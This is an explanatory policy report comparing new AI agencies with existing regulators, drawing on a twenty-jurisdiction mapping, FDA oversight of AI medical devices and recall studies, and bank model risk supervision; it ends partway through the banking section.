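# Overseeing AI Through New Bodies or Existing Institutions

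## Two ways to oversee AI and how to compare them

AI oversight is the work public authorities do to keep artificial intelligence systems within the law and to limit the harm those systems cause. Hospitals use AI to help read scans, banks to judge borrowers, and employers to sift job applications. All of these fields had regulators long before AI reached them. A government can therefore add AI to the work of existing authorities or set up a new body that deals only with AI.

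The United States has not settled whether to oversee AI through a new body or existing institutions. In March, the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked Congress to create no new federal rulemaking body for AI and to rely on existing regulators with subject expertise and on industry-led standards. In July, two members of the House of Representatives, one from each party, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would put a new official in charge of rules for the most powerful AI models.

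### Designs and functions

An extended institution is a regulator, supervisor or chain of command that existed before AI and now also covers it. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges medical devices that contain AI alongside all other devices. A purpose-built AI body is one that a government created specifically to test, supervise or regulate AI, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. In a combined design, a central AI body supplies expertise or minimum rules, and sector regulators (authorities responsible for one field, such as medicines or aviation) handle enforcement. The European Union comes close to this. Its AI Office supervises the makers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which other firms build into their products, while authorities in the member states enforce much of the rest.

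A body's origin is a poor guide to what it can do. Oversight involves at least five jobs: setting rules, testing systems, approving them before use, investigating when something goes wrong, and punishing. Few bodies do all five. The UK institute runs evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves) on frontier models, the most capable current general-purpose models. But Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) record in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that the institute has no statutory mandate and tests only the models that companies choose to submit. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), by contrast, can investigate and penalise a firm for deceiving customers with AI, but it approves no AI product in advance.

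The FRONTIER Act would divide the jobs differently again. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules, receive incident reports, and license and supervise outside organisations to do the verifying.

People who call for "an AI agency" often want different things. Some want a testing laboratory, and others want an authority that can refuse a licence. Most objections to the licensing authority barely apply to the laboratory.

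### The case for a new agency

Advocates of a new agency tend to start with how old the existing law is. *Artificial intelligence is another reason for a new digital agency*, a 2023 commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, points out that the FTC's principal statute dates from 1914 and that regulators acting separately in their own sectors do not amount to a national policy. It proposes a specialised federal agency with well-paid experts. The agency would identify and measure a risk, bring in industry specialists to help draft a code of behaviour, decide whether the draft was good enough, and penalise firms that broke the code.

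A statute's age doesn't show that it fails to cover AI. Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, said in 2023 that "there is no AI exception to the laws on the books", and the Brookings commentary quotes her and agrees. *A Digital Regulator Must Be Empowered to Address AI Issues* (MacCarthy, 2023) reports a fuller list from another FTC commissioner, Alvaro Bedoya, who said that AI is subject to the laws on unfair and deceptive practices, on discrimination in credit, jobs and housing, and on product liability. To show that old law is inadequate, an advocate needs examples of harm that no existing statute covers, and the Brookings commentary doesn't give any. The commentary's procedure for writing codes also carries a risk, because industry specialists would take part from the first draft, which would give companies that want lenient rules a chance to shape them.

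Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, argues more specifically for a specialised AI agency, because no existing body has authority across sectors. Government testing institutes understand AI models, but they cannot classify a system, set conditions on its release or order a recall. Sector regulators have similar powers, but only within their own fields. The new agency would take its mission from the FDA and its administrative design from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created after the 2008 financial crisis. Hilbert justifies it by two features of AI: models are opaque, so judging them takes expert staff that ordinary courts lack, and the harm can be severe or very widespread, so somebody has to be able to act before it happens, whereas lawsuits take years.

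To show the scale, Hilbert uses OpenAI's estimate that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. With 900 million weekly users, that comes to 630,000 people. Some systems with serious consequences could require the agency's authorisation before sale, while spell-checkers and entertainment recommendations would stay under ordinary liability law.

The 630,000 figure counts people who show signs of illness, whether or not the chatbot caused it, and it does not show whether a new agency would reduce the number. A legislature might also be able to close the gap that Hilbert describes at lower cost by giving an existing testing institute the power to act on its results.

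Approval before sale is also difficult because developers update AI systems weekly or even daily, and an audit may be out of date before the auditor finishes it. Hilbert cites a child-safety benchmark on which OpenAI's models scored 8 percent for resisting emotional grooming and manipulation in 2024, 90 percent in December 2025, and 77 percent in March 2026. Hilbert takes this to show that safety is a business choice that outsiders can audit, which seems right. But the thirteen-point drop also means that approval of one version is weak evidence that the next is safe. An agency that approves systems before sale would therefore need to keep testing them after release, which takes more staff than testing them once.

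### The case for existing regulators

*The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*, a 2023 paper from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes two arguments against a single AI regulator. It grants that AI has a common core of technical knowledge, but argues first that deciding whether a use of AI in policing or transport is acceptable mostly takes knowledge of policing or transport, which dozens of agencies already have. An agency with power over every use of AI would, on this view, end up regulating the whole economy. The paper's second argument is that the new agency would be prone to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates. Established AI companies would help to shape the first rules and could use them to raise their rivals' costs.

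The point about expertise is sound but limited. R Street also cites the federal government's 2.1 million civilian workers, 15 cabinet agencies and more than 430 departments, but this tally doesn't show how many of those workers could test a frontier model. R Street's claim that regulators of a single industry run the highest risk of capture is harder to reconcile with the rest of its argument, because it describes many existing sector regulators better than it describes an agency covering the whole economy. Capture is a serious concern, however, for a narrower new body that licenses only the handful of companies at the frontier.

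Evidence from other fields suggests that a regulator is not safer just because it is well established. Davies and Smakman (2024), in *New rules?*, a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, drew on case studies of British regulation of medicines, finance and carbon emissions. They found that sector regulators can become less effective when the government also tells them to promote innovation or competitiveness. Mature systems guarded against undue influence by having independent institutions that could check one another. Davies and Smakman also concluded that industry-led schemes cannot replace public oversight with real enforcement powers, which counts against the second half of the White House's formula. Their evidence is limited because it comes from only three British regimes, none of them about AI.

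In 2023, AI companies did not consistently side with the regulators they already knew. R Street reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and other witnesses at a Senate hearing on 16 May that year at least partly embraced a licensing regime for powerful AI systems and a new federal agency to run it. R Street treats this as a warning sign. But MacCarthy notes reports from the same spring that large companies were urging European lawmakers not to class general-purpose AI as inherently risky. Firms' preferences seem to have depended on which rules were being considered, and they are weak evidence for either design.

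### Trade-offs and the combined design

Creating a new AI body also means deciding where to place it. *Options for an AI Governance Entity*, a short draft memo from May 2023 by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US policy group, compares three locations.

| Location | Points in favour | Points against |
|---|---|---|
| Standalone agency | Gathers expertise and institutional memory; fewer problems slip between agencies | Slow and costly to set up; may struggle to recruit; pulls decisions away from sector experts |
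| Office inside an existing agency | Uses the host's staff and legal authority; probably cheaper | The host's mission may narrow its view; weak where another agency has authority; risk of rubber-stamping |
| Unit in the White House | Neutral ground between agencies | Cannot regulate directly; limited hold over independent agencies |

The memo also weighs the pros and cons of two staffing options. Permanent employees build up government capacity and have fewer conflicts of interest, but they cost more, and fewer people move between government and industry. Fellows on loan from companies and universities are cheaper and bring current skills, but a developer may hesitate to submit a model to an office where outsiders do the analysis. These claims are plausible, but the memo offers no evidence for them. It can't show, for instance, whether slow recruitment delays a new agency by one year or five.

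*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a 2026 critique on the forum LessWrong, applies the recruitment worry to a specific bill. It predicts that the bill in its current state would produce "an unprepared, underpowered office". This is one commentator's forecast, but it is a fair reply to the idea that a new office will have expertise simply because it has been created.

Combined designs try to get the benefits of both. MacCarthy describes a proposal by the economist Anton Korinek and others for an agency with enforcement powers over general-purpose models. The agency would also give sector regulators technical knowledge, so that a bank supervisor and a transport regulator would not each have to work out how to test the same model. MacCarthy has a different agency in mind for the digital industries. It would deal with AI only when used in the fields it oversees, such as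 social media and search, and would not regulate general-purpose models.

The weak point of a combined design is the handover between the central body and the sector regulator. When the central body finds a dangerous flaw and the regulator has the power to order a fix, the design works only if the finding reaches the regulator quickly and someone there is required to act on it.

### Where twenty jurisdictions have put the work

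Schwab and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on what governments have chosen so far. Their mapping covers the European Union and nineteen other jurisdictions, including the UK, Japan, Brazil, India and Kenya. They included only jurisdictions that do not host a developer of frontier models, which excludes the United States and China. They also left out defence and national security, where many of the rules are secret.

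In June and July 2026, a team of five searched laws, official guidance, strategies and draft bills for provisions on four matters: systemic risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions (with the monitoring that goes with them), and serious incident reporting. Where a complete search turned up nothing, they recorded the absence as a finding, and outside experts checked the results. The team found 382 relevant provisions in 101 instruments.

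Those texts name 144 "governance actors", a broad term that includes ministries and advisory bodies as well as regulators. Thirty-one were created because of AI. Another 84 are older bodies that have gained a formal AI mandate, and 29 are older bodies whose work touches AI without one. Older bodies therefore make up nearly four in five of the total. Excluding the 29 without a formal mandate, they make up 84 of 115, or 73 percent. Only nine of the 144 are dedicated AI regulators.

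The two groups differ more sharply in their powers. Of all 144 bodies, 48 percent have some enforcement power. Only four of the 31 that exist because of AI do: the EU's AI Office, two bodies in the United Arab Emirates, and a Kenyan commissioner's office that so far exists only in a bill. This means about 58 percent of the older bodies have enforcement powers. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI models, but only the EU's can act on its findings.

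Existing institutions get much of their power from relationships they already have with the firms they oversee. Schwab and colleagues found five sets of AI guidance for financial firms, none of them a statute, and classed 15 of their 21 provisions as enforceable in practice. A supervisor that already licenses a bank and meets it regularly can raise concerns about its AI at the next meeting. But these existing relationships also limit oversight. Financial firms report fraud, outages and data breaches, so they may not have to report an AI failure that involves none of these, however bad it is. Sector rules also rarely cover the underlying model. Of 97 provisions in sector-specific instruments, four cover evaluating a general-purpose model itself, and none of the four is enforceable.

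The mapping does not show that extending existing institutions is the better approach. Governments may do it because it is quick and cheap. The researchers recorded powers as the documents state them, without checking whether a body has the staff or money to use them, or whether anybody reports incidents in practice. A body can also have more influence than its formal powers suggest. A Japanese interviewee told the researchers that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey". The researchers also based their categories partly on the EU's AI Act, which made the EU likely to look complete. The mapping does establish that, in these jurisdictions, the power to test frontier models and the power to punish their makers are split between different people.

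### Three tests

Documents alone won't show which design works better. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) scores eight governments on what their policies provide, but explicitly does not estimate whether enforcement succeeds. Comparing real bodies requires questions that their track records can answer. Three useful ones are whether a body catches failures, whether it keeps expertise, and whether it makes someone answerable.

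A comparison of how the two approaches handle failures should cover who found each problem, when, and what followed. Hilbert cites a hiring system from 2020 that automatically rejected women over 54 and men over 59. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US agency for job discrimination, brought the case, and the company agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000. An existing regulator therefore established the failure and secured a payment, but about three years after the system rejected applicants. Finding the fault before anyone applied would count for much more in the regulator's favor.

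Raw counts of failures mislead. Take an invented example. In one year body A's field has 100 AI failures and A catches 60 of them, while body B's field has 40 and B catches 20. A reports three times as many failures as B, and a newspaper might conclude that A presides over a mess. The better measure is the detection rate, the share of real failures that a body finds:

- Body A: 60 ÷ 100 = 60 percent
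- Body B: 20 ÷ 40 = 50 percent

A is better than B at detecting failures, but by much less than the three-to-one count suggests. A also misses more failures (40 against B's 20) because there are more for it to find.

In practice, nobody knows totals like the 100 and 40 in this example, but a second, independent search can help estimate them. Suppose an outside auditor examines A's field and finds 30 failures, 18 of which A had already caught. A's detection rate is then roughly 18 ÷ 30, or 60 percent. Since A caught 60 failures, the total is about 60 ÷ 0.6 = 100. This method assumes that the auditor and A do not both look in the same easy places. If they do, their findings will overlap too much and the estimate of A's detection rate will be too high.

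Few places collect the figures needed for even a rough estimate. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied have no rule of their own requiring serious incidents to be reported. Of the 127 prohibitions they found, 56 percent do not indicate who would notice a breach. A low number of reported failures may therefore mean that failures are rare or that no one is checking for them.

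Expertise is easier to observe. The relevant facts are how many technical staff a body has for its workload, how their pay compares with pay at the companies it oversees, how many leave each year, and whether a minister or president can dismiss its leaders at will. Dismissal matters because an expert who can lose the job over an unwelcome finding has a reason not to make one. Partly for this reason, Davies and Smakman put independence, resources and a basis in statute first among their lessons. R Street's distinction also applies, because a body may be strong in machine learning and know little about hospitals, or the reverse, so staff with each kind of knowledge should be counted separately.

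A party is responsible for a failure when it has a duty to prevent or catch it, the power to do so, and something to lose if it doesn't. The same named party must meet all three conditions. AI makes this difficult because one company may supply the data, a second train the model, a third adapt it and a fourth sell it to the public, and each can blame the others. Hilbert would divide the blame according to what each party decided and could have foreseen, and in some cases would make the company prove that it took adequate care.

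Many existing duties fall short of this standard. Schwab and colleagues found 27 provisions that require or recommend reporting serious incidents. Nineteen state no consequence for failing to report, and only three state both a deadline and a consequence.

The test applies to overseers as well as to companies. An institute that finds a dangerous flaw but has no power to delay a release can't fairly be blamed when the developer releases the model anyway. A regulator that has this power but no duty to look for flaws can always say that nobody told it about them. Government use of AI raises a further problem because the state may be both the user and the overseer. The rules for Brazil's courts and for Japanese public procurement require public bodies to report AI incidents to another part of the same state, which creates a record but no accountability to anyone outside the state.

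## Medical devices: AI under the US Food and Drug Administration

The oldest product on the FDA's list of AI devices dates from 1995. Congress has never passed a separate law for these products, whereas the EU has written a general AI law alongside its device rules. The FDA reviews AI devices under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, using the same risk classes and recall procedures that it applies to heart monitors and hip implants. The FDA is therefore a clear example of an extended institution, and there are thirty years of records for evaluating it.

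### Getting an imaging tool onto the market

In September 2026, DeepHealth obtained FDA clearance for Chest XRay, software that finds and marks suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays. According to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026), the company built it on a foundation model, a large model that developers adapt to particular tasks.

Software of this kind is a medical device because its maker intends it for a medical purpose. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a brief for Congress, describes three classes of device based on risk: Class I (low), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high). Makers in every class must register, follow quality rules and report adverse events. The classes differ mainly in how much the FDA checks a device before it is sold. Most AI devices so far have been in Class II.

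The maker of a Class II device usually files a 510(k) notification, named after a section of the Act. The maker picks a device already legally on sale, known as the predicate, and argues that the new product is "substantially equivalent" to it in intended use, technological characteristics and performance. FDA reviewers accept or reject this argument without having to decide whether patients will do better with the tool. A maker can satisfy them without a prospective study, in which clinicians try the tool on new patients.

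The FDA can find a new device equivalent to an older one even when the two differ considerably. In December 2025 it cleared UpDoc, an app that talks with diabetes patients and helps them adjust their insulin under a plan their doctor has set. The FDA's decision summary lists the predicate as the d-Nav System, an older product that calculates insulin doses. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, an analysis by a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, notes that both products determine the next insulin dose and that adding a conversational agent did not require UpDoc to take a different regulatory route. The comparison covers the most dangerous function, setting the dose, but is much less informative about what happens when the agent mishears a blood sugar reading.

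A maker with a new type of low-risk or moderate-risk device and no suitable predicate can file a De Novo request. If the FDA grants it, the product starts a new category, and later makers can use it as their predicate. Class III devices generally need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness. Few AI products take either route. Mesko, in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 AI devices in September 2026. Of these, 1,553, or about 96 percent, came through 510(k), which relies on comparison with an earlier product. Another 40 came through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval.

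### Updating a cleared device

The FDA regulates devices on the assumption that they stay largely the same after sale. AI developers want to retrain and adjust their products, but a significant change ordinarily requires a new submission. In 2022 Congress authorised predetermined change control plans, in which the maker describes in advance which changes it intends to make and how it will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without filing again. In its clearance letter for UpDoc, the FDA approved such a plan but still required a new notification for a major change in intended use.

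For an X-ray tool, a plan might permit retraining on images from new scanners as long as accuracy on a fixed set of test images stays above an agreed level. It would probably not permit switching the tool from adult patients to children.

This partly solves the problem that approval of one version is weak evidence about the next. But the maker runs the tests, so the FDA relies on a method it approved and on results it may not see until something goes wrong. Many changes still go through review. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) found that 12 of the 86 AI devices authorised between April and June had records mentioning a change plan. The same analysis also found 12 "Special 510(k)s", shorter filings for changes to a maker's own device, some of which altered what the model produces or which patients it covers.

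### Adverse events, recalls and who answers for them

Suppose a cleared X-ray tool starts to miss collapsed lungs on images from one brand of scanner. A radiologist may notice and tell the hospital or the maker. Makers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, while individual clinicians can generally choose whether to report. The FDA puts reports into a public database.

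The maker may then start a recall. The FDA uses the word for corrections as well as removals, so a software recall can be a patch. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, explain that firms begin almost all recalls voluntarily. The FDA can order one if a firm leaves a dangerous device in use, but it rarely has to. The maker also works out the root cause, and the FDA checks whether the explanation makes sense. Chen and colleagues found that device design and software design accounted for half of the recalls of AI devices. Design faults are present before the first sale, so reviewers had a chance to find at least some of them.

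| Stage | Manufacturer | FDA | Hospital and clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before sale | Tests the device and supplies the evidence | Accepts or refuses the evidence | No formal role |
| Update | Tests the change and keeps to any agreed plan | Approves the plan; reviews changes outside it | Install the new version and watch for problems |
| Daily use | Keeps the product working as described | Depends largely on reports from others | Hospital vets the tool; clinician decides about the patient |
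| Adverse event | Must report | Collects and examines reports | Hospital must report serious harm; clinicians may |
| Recall | Starts it, finds the cause and fixes the fault | Checks the explanation; can order a recall | Apply the fix or stop using the device |

For most of these stages, the manufacturer has a duty, the power to carry it out, and something to lose. Responsibility is less clear in daily use. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that vendors ought to supply products that keep working well, but that in her experience this is "not always happening". She said large academic hospitals examine their AI tools closely. A small hospital with no data scientists would struggle to do the same.

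Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing hospitals and doctors have lobbied the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of devices that use generative AI, models that produce new text or images. They argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate the tools. The groups have an obvious interest in this answer, but they are mostly right about who can evaluate a model. Local failures are the exception, because only the hospital knows that it replaced a scanner last month or that its patients are much older than the ones in the maker's test data. A rule that made developers responsible for everything would leave nobody with a reason to watch for such problems.

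Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rates accountability under the FDA's regime for AI devices as "strong", the top of a four-point scale. Rost gives this rating because the public can see decision summaries and adverse event reports, makers have to justify themselves before a competent body, and the FDA can withdraw a product's authorisation. This is one analyst's rating, and it mostly describes the FDA's hold over manufacturers, not how a vendor and a hospital should share the blame for a tool that slowly gets worse. The FDA itself faces no fixed penalty for clearing a bad device, although Congress can call its leaders in to explain.

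### How many devices, and is any of them generative?

The Congressional Research Service put the number of authorised AI devices at about 1,450 in June 2026. The FDA revised its AI device list on 4 September, according to *CDRH New*, the device centre's log of updates, and a count by Mesko published that month found 1,614 devices, 1,230 of them in radiology. Even the longer list is incomplete, because the agency finds AI devices mainly by looking for AI terms in public summaries and device classifications, according to its *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* page.

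A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that none of these devices uses generative AI, and Mesko reports the same. But the law firm Steptoe notes that UpDoc's maker bills it as the first FDA-cleared medical software with patient-facing large language models, the type of generative AI behind chatbots. In UpDoc, a fixed algorithm works out the dose and the language model handles the conversation. The official statement seems to hold only if the FDA leaves out devices in which generative AI plays a supporting part. On the available evidence, the agency has cleared a product with a generative component, but has not authorised one in which the model's own output is the diagnosis or the treatment.

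Companies' announcements can blur this further. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), a company press release from late November, concerns software that drafts radiology reports. A breakthrough designation gives a maker closer contact with reviewers and priority review, but it does not authorize the maker to sell the device.

### What two recall studies found

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, August 2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall database as of late November 2024. It found that 60 devices, or 6.3 percent, had been recalled, accounting for 182 recall events. The researchers counted each pairing of a device with a recall number as a separate event, so one underlying fault can produce several. Diagnostic or measurement errors made up 109 of the 182 events.

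About 43 percent of the recall events (79 of 182) came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. This is a share of recall events, not of devices. The same researchers estimated that 96.6 percent of devices had no recall in their first year.

Lee and colleagues also looked at whether makers had reported any clinical validation, meaning a test on patients or patient data. After adjustment for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Tinglong Dai, one of the researchers, told MedTech Dive that companies skip clinical studies because the 510(k) route doesn't require them. He suggested that the FDA might revoke a clearance after five years if the maker has still published no evidence that the device works.

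Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, asked a similar question with a different method. They followed 903 devices from authorisation until their first recall or 31 August 2024, whichever came first, and modelled the hazard, which is the rate of first recalls among devices not yet recalled. Makers recalled 43 devices (4.8 percent), after a median of 458 days. Devices with missing information about clinical studies had a hazard 1.39 times that of devices with published studies.

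The 95 percent credible interval for that ratio runs from 0.84 to 3.52. A value of 1 would mean no difference, so the data are compatible with no link, or even with slightly fewer recalls among the devices with missing information. This uncertainty isn't surprising with only 43 recalls. The result is in the same direction as Lee's, but on its own it would be a poor basis for a new rule.

Both studies also depend on what makers chose to publish. The FDA cautions that its public summaries leave out most of the information a maker may submit, so some devices "without validation" may have had a study that isn't public. Hayes (2025), in *Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA*, describes the gaps found in an earlier analysis of 903 devices. Clinical performance studies were available for 505 devices, makers of almost a quarter said they had done none, and for nearly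 a fifth it was unclear from the documents whether any had been done.

### Why the counts differ, and what a recall is evidence of

Lee and colleagues found 17 more recalled devices than Ren and colleagues, partly because they had 47 more devices and searched the database almost three months later. Those differences probably explain less than half of the gap. If 3.4 percent of devices have their first recall within a year, 950 new devices would have about eight first recalls in three months, and the rate is lower for older devices.

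The rest may come from how each team matched recalls to devices. Ren's team measured the time from authorisation to recall, which excludes recalls that began before authorisation. Lee's chart of recall timing has a category for recalls before clearance. Any recalls in that category presumably involved an earlier version of the product, and counting them would raise the total. Ren's count of 43 also provides little independent confirmation, because the study very likely shares a dataset with the earlier analysis that Hayes describes. Both have the same 903 devices, cut-off date and 43 recalls.

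A higher recall count can reflect better monitoring as well as weaker FDA review, because every recall means that a faulty device passed review and reached users, and that someone later found the fault. If two X-ray tools have the same flaw, one maker might monitor its product, find the flaw in three months and issue a recall, while the other never checks. The careful maker's product would then look worse in the recall statistics, even though the two tools are equally flawed.

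Lee and colleagues found that publicly traded companies made 53 percent of the devices but accounted for 92 percent of the recall events. They suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. But large companies also tend to have more units in use and more staff handling complaints, and both would lead to more recalls even if their devices were no worse. The figures are not enough to separate the two explanations. They also can't be used to calculate a detection rate, because nobody knows how many faulty devices are still in use without a recall.

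The slow corrections are harder to explain away. When Lee's study ended, 108 of the 182 recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

### Expertise and review capacity

The FDA has built up specialist knowledge inside the existing agency. Its Digital Health Center of Excellence is part of the device centre, alongside reviewers who know radiology or cardiology. In August 2026 the unit led a discussion paper on generative AI devices, which the FDA (2026) published for comment. David Giese, a partner at Innolitics, writes in the firm's *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026) that the agency is slow with new technology at first and improves as reviewers gain experience, as happened with radiology software. Innolitics earns money from the FDA review process, so it knows the process well but also has a reason to stay on good terms with the agency.

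Job cuts put that knowledge at risk in 2025. In February the administration dismissed recently hired FDA staff, including some who worked on medical devices, and the Associated Press reported within days that the agency was asking some of them to return. In March the health department announced a further cut of about 3,500 FDA jobs, which it said would spare device reviewers. The episode shows a weakness of extended institutions that is unrelated to AI. A cut to the whole agency can eliminate a small specialist team that nobody meant to target.

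Authorisations did not fall sharply after the workforce changes. Mesko's figures show 235 AI devices authorised in 2024 and 335 in 2025. Innolitics counted 86 in the second quarter of 2026, against 91 a year earlier. The FDA did not update its AI list from September 2024 to July 2025, but Lenz (2025), in *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*, judged that the delay was probably unrelated to the workforce changes because it had begun before them.

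Output is only a partial measure of capacity, because a hurried review adds one device to the total just as a careful one does. If the cuts led reviewers to miss more faults, the evidence would come later, as recalls, and only if somebody noticed the faults.

Generative AI will mean more work for the same staff. A chatbot can receive so many inputs that nobody can test them all. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, describes the agency's answer as a "competency-based" approach, modeled on how the medical profession assesses doctors. The maker would test the device on benchmarks, confirm the results with real users or clinical experts, and keep monitoring the device after sale. The FDA has also proposed letting developers of the underlying models submit confidential files about them, so that reviewers know what a device maker has built on. Filing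 would be voluntary, and a model developer that earns little from medicine may not bother.

The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty about devices before they are sold in return for more monitoring afterwards, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). That trade is reasonable only if the monitoring happens. Giese expects the FDA to require monitoring routinely but finds it unclear how the agency would enforce the requirement. Congress has ordered the FDA to report on whether it needs new powers to oversee AI devices once they are in use.

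### What escapes review

Much of the AI in medicine never reaches an FDA reviewer. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed several kinds of software from the definition of a device, including administrative tools, patient records and general wellness products. It also exempted some clinical decision-support software, which gives a health professional recommendations about a patient. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for the recommendation.

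The exemption relies on clinicians to catch bad recommendations. This works well for a warning that a patient is allergic to penicillin, which a doctor can check in seconds. It works less well for a language model, which can give fluent reasons that had little to do with how it reached its recommendation. A busy doctor may find those reasons sensible and wrongly believe they have reviewed the recommendation.

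The FDA loosened its guidance on both wellness products and decision-support software before the June congressional brief. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at the firm Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools now on sale are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". Dexcom added generative AI to its over-the-counter glucose sensors in 2024 to give wellness recommendations, and said the feature needed no premarket submission. General chatbots are also outside the FDA's remit, although one study found that nearly a quarter of people who use language models had used one for mental health. Makers of exempt software don't have a device maker's reporting duties, so failures of that software are also missing from the recall studies.

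Other products are devices, but the FDA has chosen not to enforce the requirement for prior authorisation. Under a pilot called TEMPO, makers can ask the FDA to hold off enforcing it while they collect data on real patients. MedTech Dive counted four participants in August 2026. Two of them, Limbic and Cadence, use generative AI, according to *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* in Becker's Behavioral Health.

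Limbic's service, Unpacked, uses an AI voice agent to deliver cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone. Licensed clinicians supervise every patient, and the service excludes people with suicidal thoughts or psychotic disorders. Giese describes a study in which 227 volunteers each had a session with a human therapist, a language model alone, or the same model inside Limbic's safety and reasoning software. Clinicians who did not know which was which gave Limbic's version an average of 4.5 for therapeutic skill, against 3.2 for the model alone, and rated it above the human therapists. The study covered single sessions and did not measure whether anybody got better.

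According to its page on TEMPO, the FDA has not yet evaluated whether the devices are effective for the uses in the pilot, although Giese infers from Limbic's participation that the agency considers the evidence sufficient for the market. Patients are thus using a treatment before the FDA has judged whether it works, though the maker must at least report what happens to them.

### Utah's prescription pilot

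Utah has gone further. In a 2026 pilot, the state let an AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions.

Utah runs experiments like this one through its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024. The office was set up specifically for AI, but its distinctive power is to relax state rules, through temporary agreements with companies that are testing AI products. Other states may follow. The law firm Hooper Lundy notes growing interest among states in "regulatory sandbox" programmes, which let companies test AI care under relaxed rules.

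Writing new prescriptions would be a bigger step than renewing old ones, and a state might want to phase out physician checks as experience grew. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a state let an AI prescribe acne creams on these terms:

- **Patients 1 to 100:** a physician approves each prescription before it takes effect.
- **Up to patient 500:** a physician reviews each decision afterwards.
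- **After patient 500:** a physician checks a weekly sample.

These patient counts are too small to reliably detect any but common errors. If the AI made a serious mistake with 3 percent of patients, there would be about a 5 percent chance of seeing none in the first 100. By the same reasoning, 500 patients without a mistake would rule out only error rates above roughly 0.6 percent. That may be good enough for acne creams, where most mistakes do little harm, but it would be weak evidence of safety for drugs with dangerous interactions.

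The later stages also change who is answerable. At first, a physician approves the prescription and can be held responsible for that decision. Once physicians review prescriptions only afterwards, they can catch a mistake but can't prevent it, and under weekly sampling a physician might never look at a given patient's prescription. This also weakens any claim to the federal exemption for decision-support software, which depends on a professional being able to review the recommendation. Utah can relax its own rules on prescribing, but it can't waive federal device law if the FDA decides that the software is a device.

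## Banks: AI under model risk supervision

A US bank can start using a new credit-scoring model without asking a regulator first. The FDA reviews most AI medical devices before they go on sale, but bank supervisors license the bank rather than its software. They then regularly check how managers run the bank, and at the largest banks examiners work on site all year.

Three federal agencies do most bank supervision: the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees national banks, the Federal Reserve, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). State regulators supervise the banks they charter, alongside the Fed or the FDIC. Supervisors have overseen AI mainly through model risk management, the practices by which a bank tests, approves, monitors and limits the models it relies on. The Fed and the OCC described those practices in April 2011 in a guidance letter known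 as SR 11-7, which the FDIC adopted in 2017. Banks had been using formulas to judge borrowers for decades before the letter, so supervisors already had a procedure for overseeing models when machine learning arrived.

### One credit score under the 2011 guidance

A hypothetical bank wants to predict which personal loan applicants will fall 90 days behind within two years. Its analysts fit a formula to 50,000 past loans. The formula turns an applicant's income, debts and payment history into a probability of default.

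SR 11-7 defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The bank's formula clearly qualifies, and it would even if one input were a loan officer's opinion of the applicant, because the output is a number.

The developers first write down what the formula is for, which data they used and why they chose this method. They then test it on loans that were not used to build it, including loans from later years, because a formula built on loans from a boom may do well on other loans from that boom but badly on loans made just before a recession. The written purpose matters because SR 11-7 treated misuse as a source of risk alongside error. For example, a formula that is sound for personal loans can work poorly for small businesses.

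People who neither built the formula nor depend on it for their business then validate it. They check whether the design makes sense, whether the bank has a way to monitor the formula in use, and whether its predictions match what borrowers did. They would probably notice that all 50,000 loans went to people the bank had approved. The bank has no repayment record for the people it turned down, so the formula may be wrong about new applicants who resemble them.

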